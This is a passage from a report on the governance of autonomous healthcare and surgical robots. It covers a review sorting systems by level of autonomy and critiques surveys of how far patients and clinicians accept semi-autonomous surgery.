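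| Category | What the system does | Systems | No governance found, or too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Senses, predicts or passes on data | 4 | 1 |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends; people act | 67 | 20 |
| A2 | Proposes, prepares or triggers an action that a person authorises or supervises | 14 | 1 |
| A3 | Acts on care without immediate human confirmation, within set rules | 8 | 2 |

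Governance here means safeguards such as human oversight, a way to override the system, and records for checking later what it did. Data protection alone does not count as governance.

Of the eight A3 systems, which act without immediate confirmation, two (25%) had no governance that the reviewers could identify or determine. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 65%, and reclassifying one system would change the share to 13% or 38%. Only three of the eight were physical robots. Ragusa and colleagues also caution that a paper may not mention a safeguard that existed.

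Several safeguards were described for each of the two A3 systems that had reached a pilot with real users, neither of which was a robot, so the gaps were in systems at an earlier stage. Four systems in the review had reached sustained use, all of them in category A1 and none of them robots. The review is therefore better evidence that researchers neglect to report governance than that hospitals are running ungoverned robots.

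Some prototypes show what a ward or home would have to decide. In one, sensors detect that a patient is about to get out of bed. A mobile robot then speaks to the patient, and a robotic arm can hand over an object. Somebody has to decide which patients the robot may approach, how long it waits before calling a nurse, and what happens if the nurse is busy. In another prototype, a caregiver sets a destination in a patient's home and a telepresence robot finds its way there, with manual control as a fallback.

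Delivery robots raise the same issue in a simpler form. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* proposes that circulating nurses coordinate them. A route that is safe in one building may cross a ramp or a crowded corridor in another, which is one reason for proposals to authorise robots site by site.

ElliQ is a companion robot that starts conversations with older people and reminds them about their routines. It is a consumer product for private homes, which have no purchase committee, and its maker does not intend it to diagnose or treat anything. Users can choose to share a weekly report with a clinician, who has to interpret it. If the clinician starts relying on the report to spot illness, the robot will have taken on a medical role that no hospital approved.

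### What patients and staff say they would accept

Of Wu and colleagues' 50 patients, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. With a sample that small, the true share among similar patients could be anywhere from about 41% to 70%. Willingness was 43% for letting the robot control the instruments (46% in the paper's abstract) and 14% for letting it make decisions that could leave the patient disabled. All the participants expected the surgeon to be physically present.

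The researchers counted "somewhat willing" as low willingness, so the rest did not all refuse. They had contacted 572 patients to find these 50, who may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviewers also described the benefits of such robots before asking about them. About a third of participants wanted the robot to have a high level of control over "considering patient preferences", although participants valued surgeons for their empathy and doubted that robots could replace it. This suggests that some people misunderstood the questions.

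Larger surveys had similar results. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, a web survey, found that people were more open to semi-autonomous than to fully autonomous systems, mainly because of worries about safety and reliability. In another survey, cited by Wu and colleagues, 72% of 727 members of the public believed that present-day robotic surgery gives better outcomes, yet 55% preferred conventional surgery. Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024), in *Robots for surgeons?*, surveyed 197 health workers and potential patients and found, unsurprisingly, that those with a positive attitude to surgical robots were much more willing to take part in robotic surgery. The survey does not show whether the attitude or the willingness came first.

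People asked about a specific operation can be quite accepting. *Acceptance of patients towards task‐autonomous robotic cochlear implantation* reports that about 16% of patients were unlikely to have the robotic operation even if their surgeon recommended it, and that no parent ruled it out for a child. The mention of a recommendation probably affected these answers, since Wu's participants also said their surgeon's advice would strongly influence them.

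Evidence from clinicians is weaker. *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) reports interviews with ten experts in Türkiye about a gynaecological robot that exists only as a design. The robot would crawl through the uterus on soft tracks, following a map made from a scan, to remove polyps or block the fallopian tubes. Gynaecologists and nurses stressed safety, ease of use and reassurance for the patient, while engineers talked more about navigation and sensors. Participants across the professions wanted a doctor to supervise the robot.

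That last result is close to circular, because the design shown to the experts already required a doctor's approval before any irreversible step and let the doctor stop the robot at any time. The experts were largely agreeing with what they had just seen. The interviews averaged 20 minutes, and the quotations are reconstructed from written notes. The paper is also inconsistent about who took part. The text counts two anaesthesiologists, but the table of participants lists none, and it lists as a nurse one person quoted in the text as a gynaecologist. There is therefore little reason to trust the reported differences between professions.

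Stated preferences still give rule-makers good evidence about what a consent form should contain, because patients know best what they want to be told. They can also identify conditions that many patients would insist on, such as having the surgeon in the room. If a hospital does not meet such a condition, its robot may go unused.

Surveys cannot establish that requiring a surgeon to be present works. A surgeon can be present and still miss an injury on the screen, as most of the surgeons in Ryu and colleagues' experiment did. A survey also cannot set a limit on force or a maximum stopping time, and finding that 56% of patients would accept a robot does not show that it is safe enough for any of them. If most people refused the robot, that alone would not justify forbidding it to a patient who understood the risks and wanted it.

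Answers about an imagined operation may also differ from what people do when a surgeon offers them a real one. Hospitals that already use bone-milling robots could check this by recording how many patients decline the robot, what the surgeon told them, and the reasons they gave.
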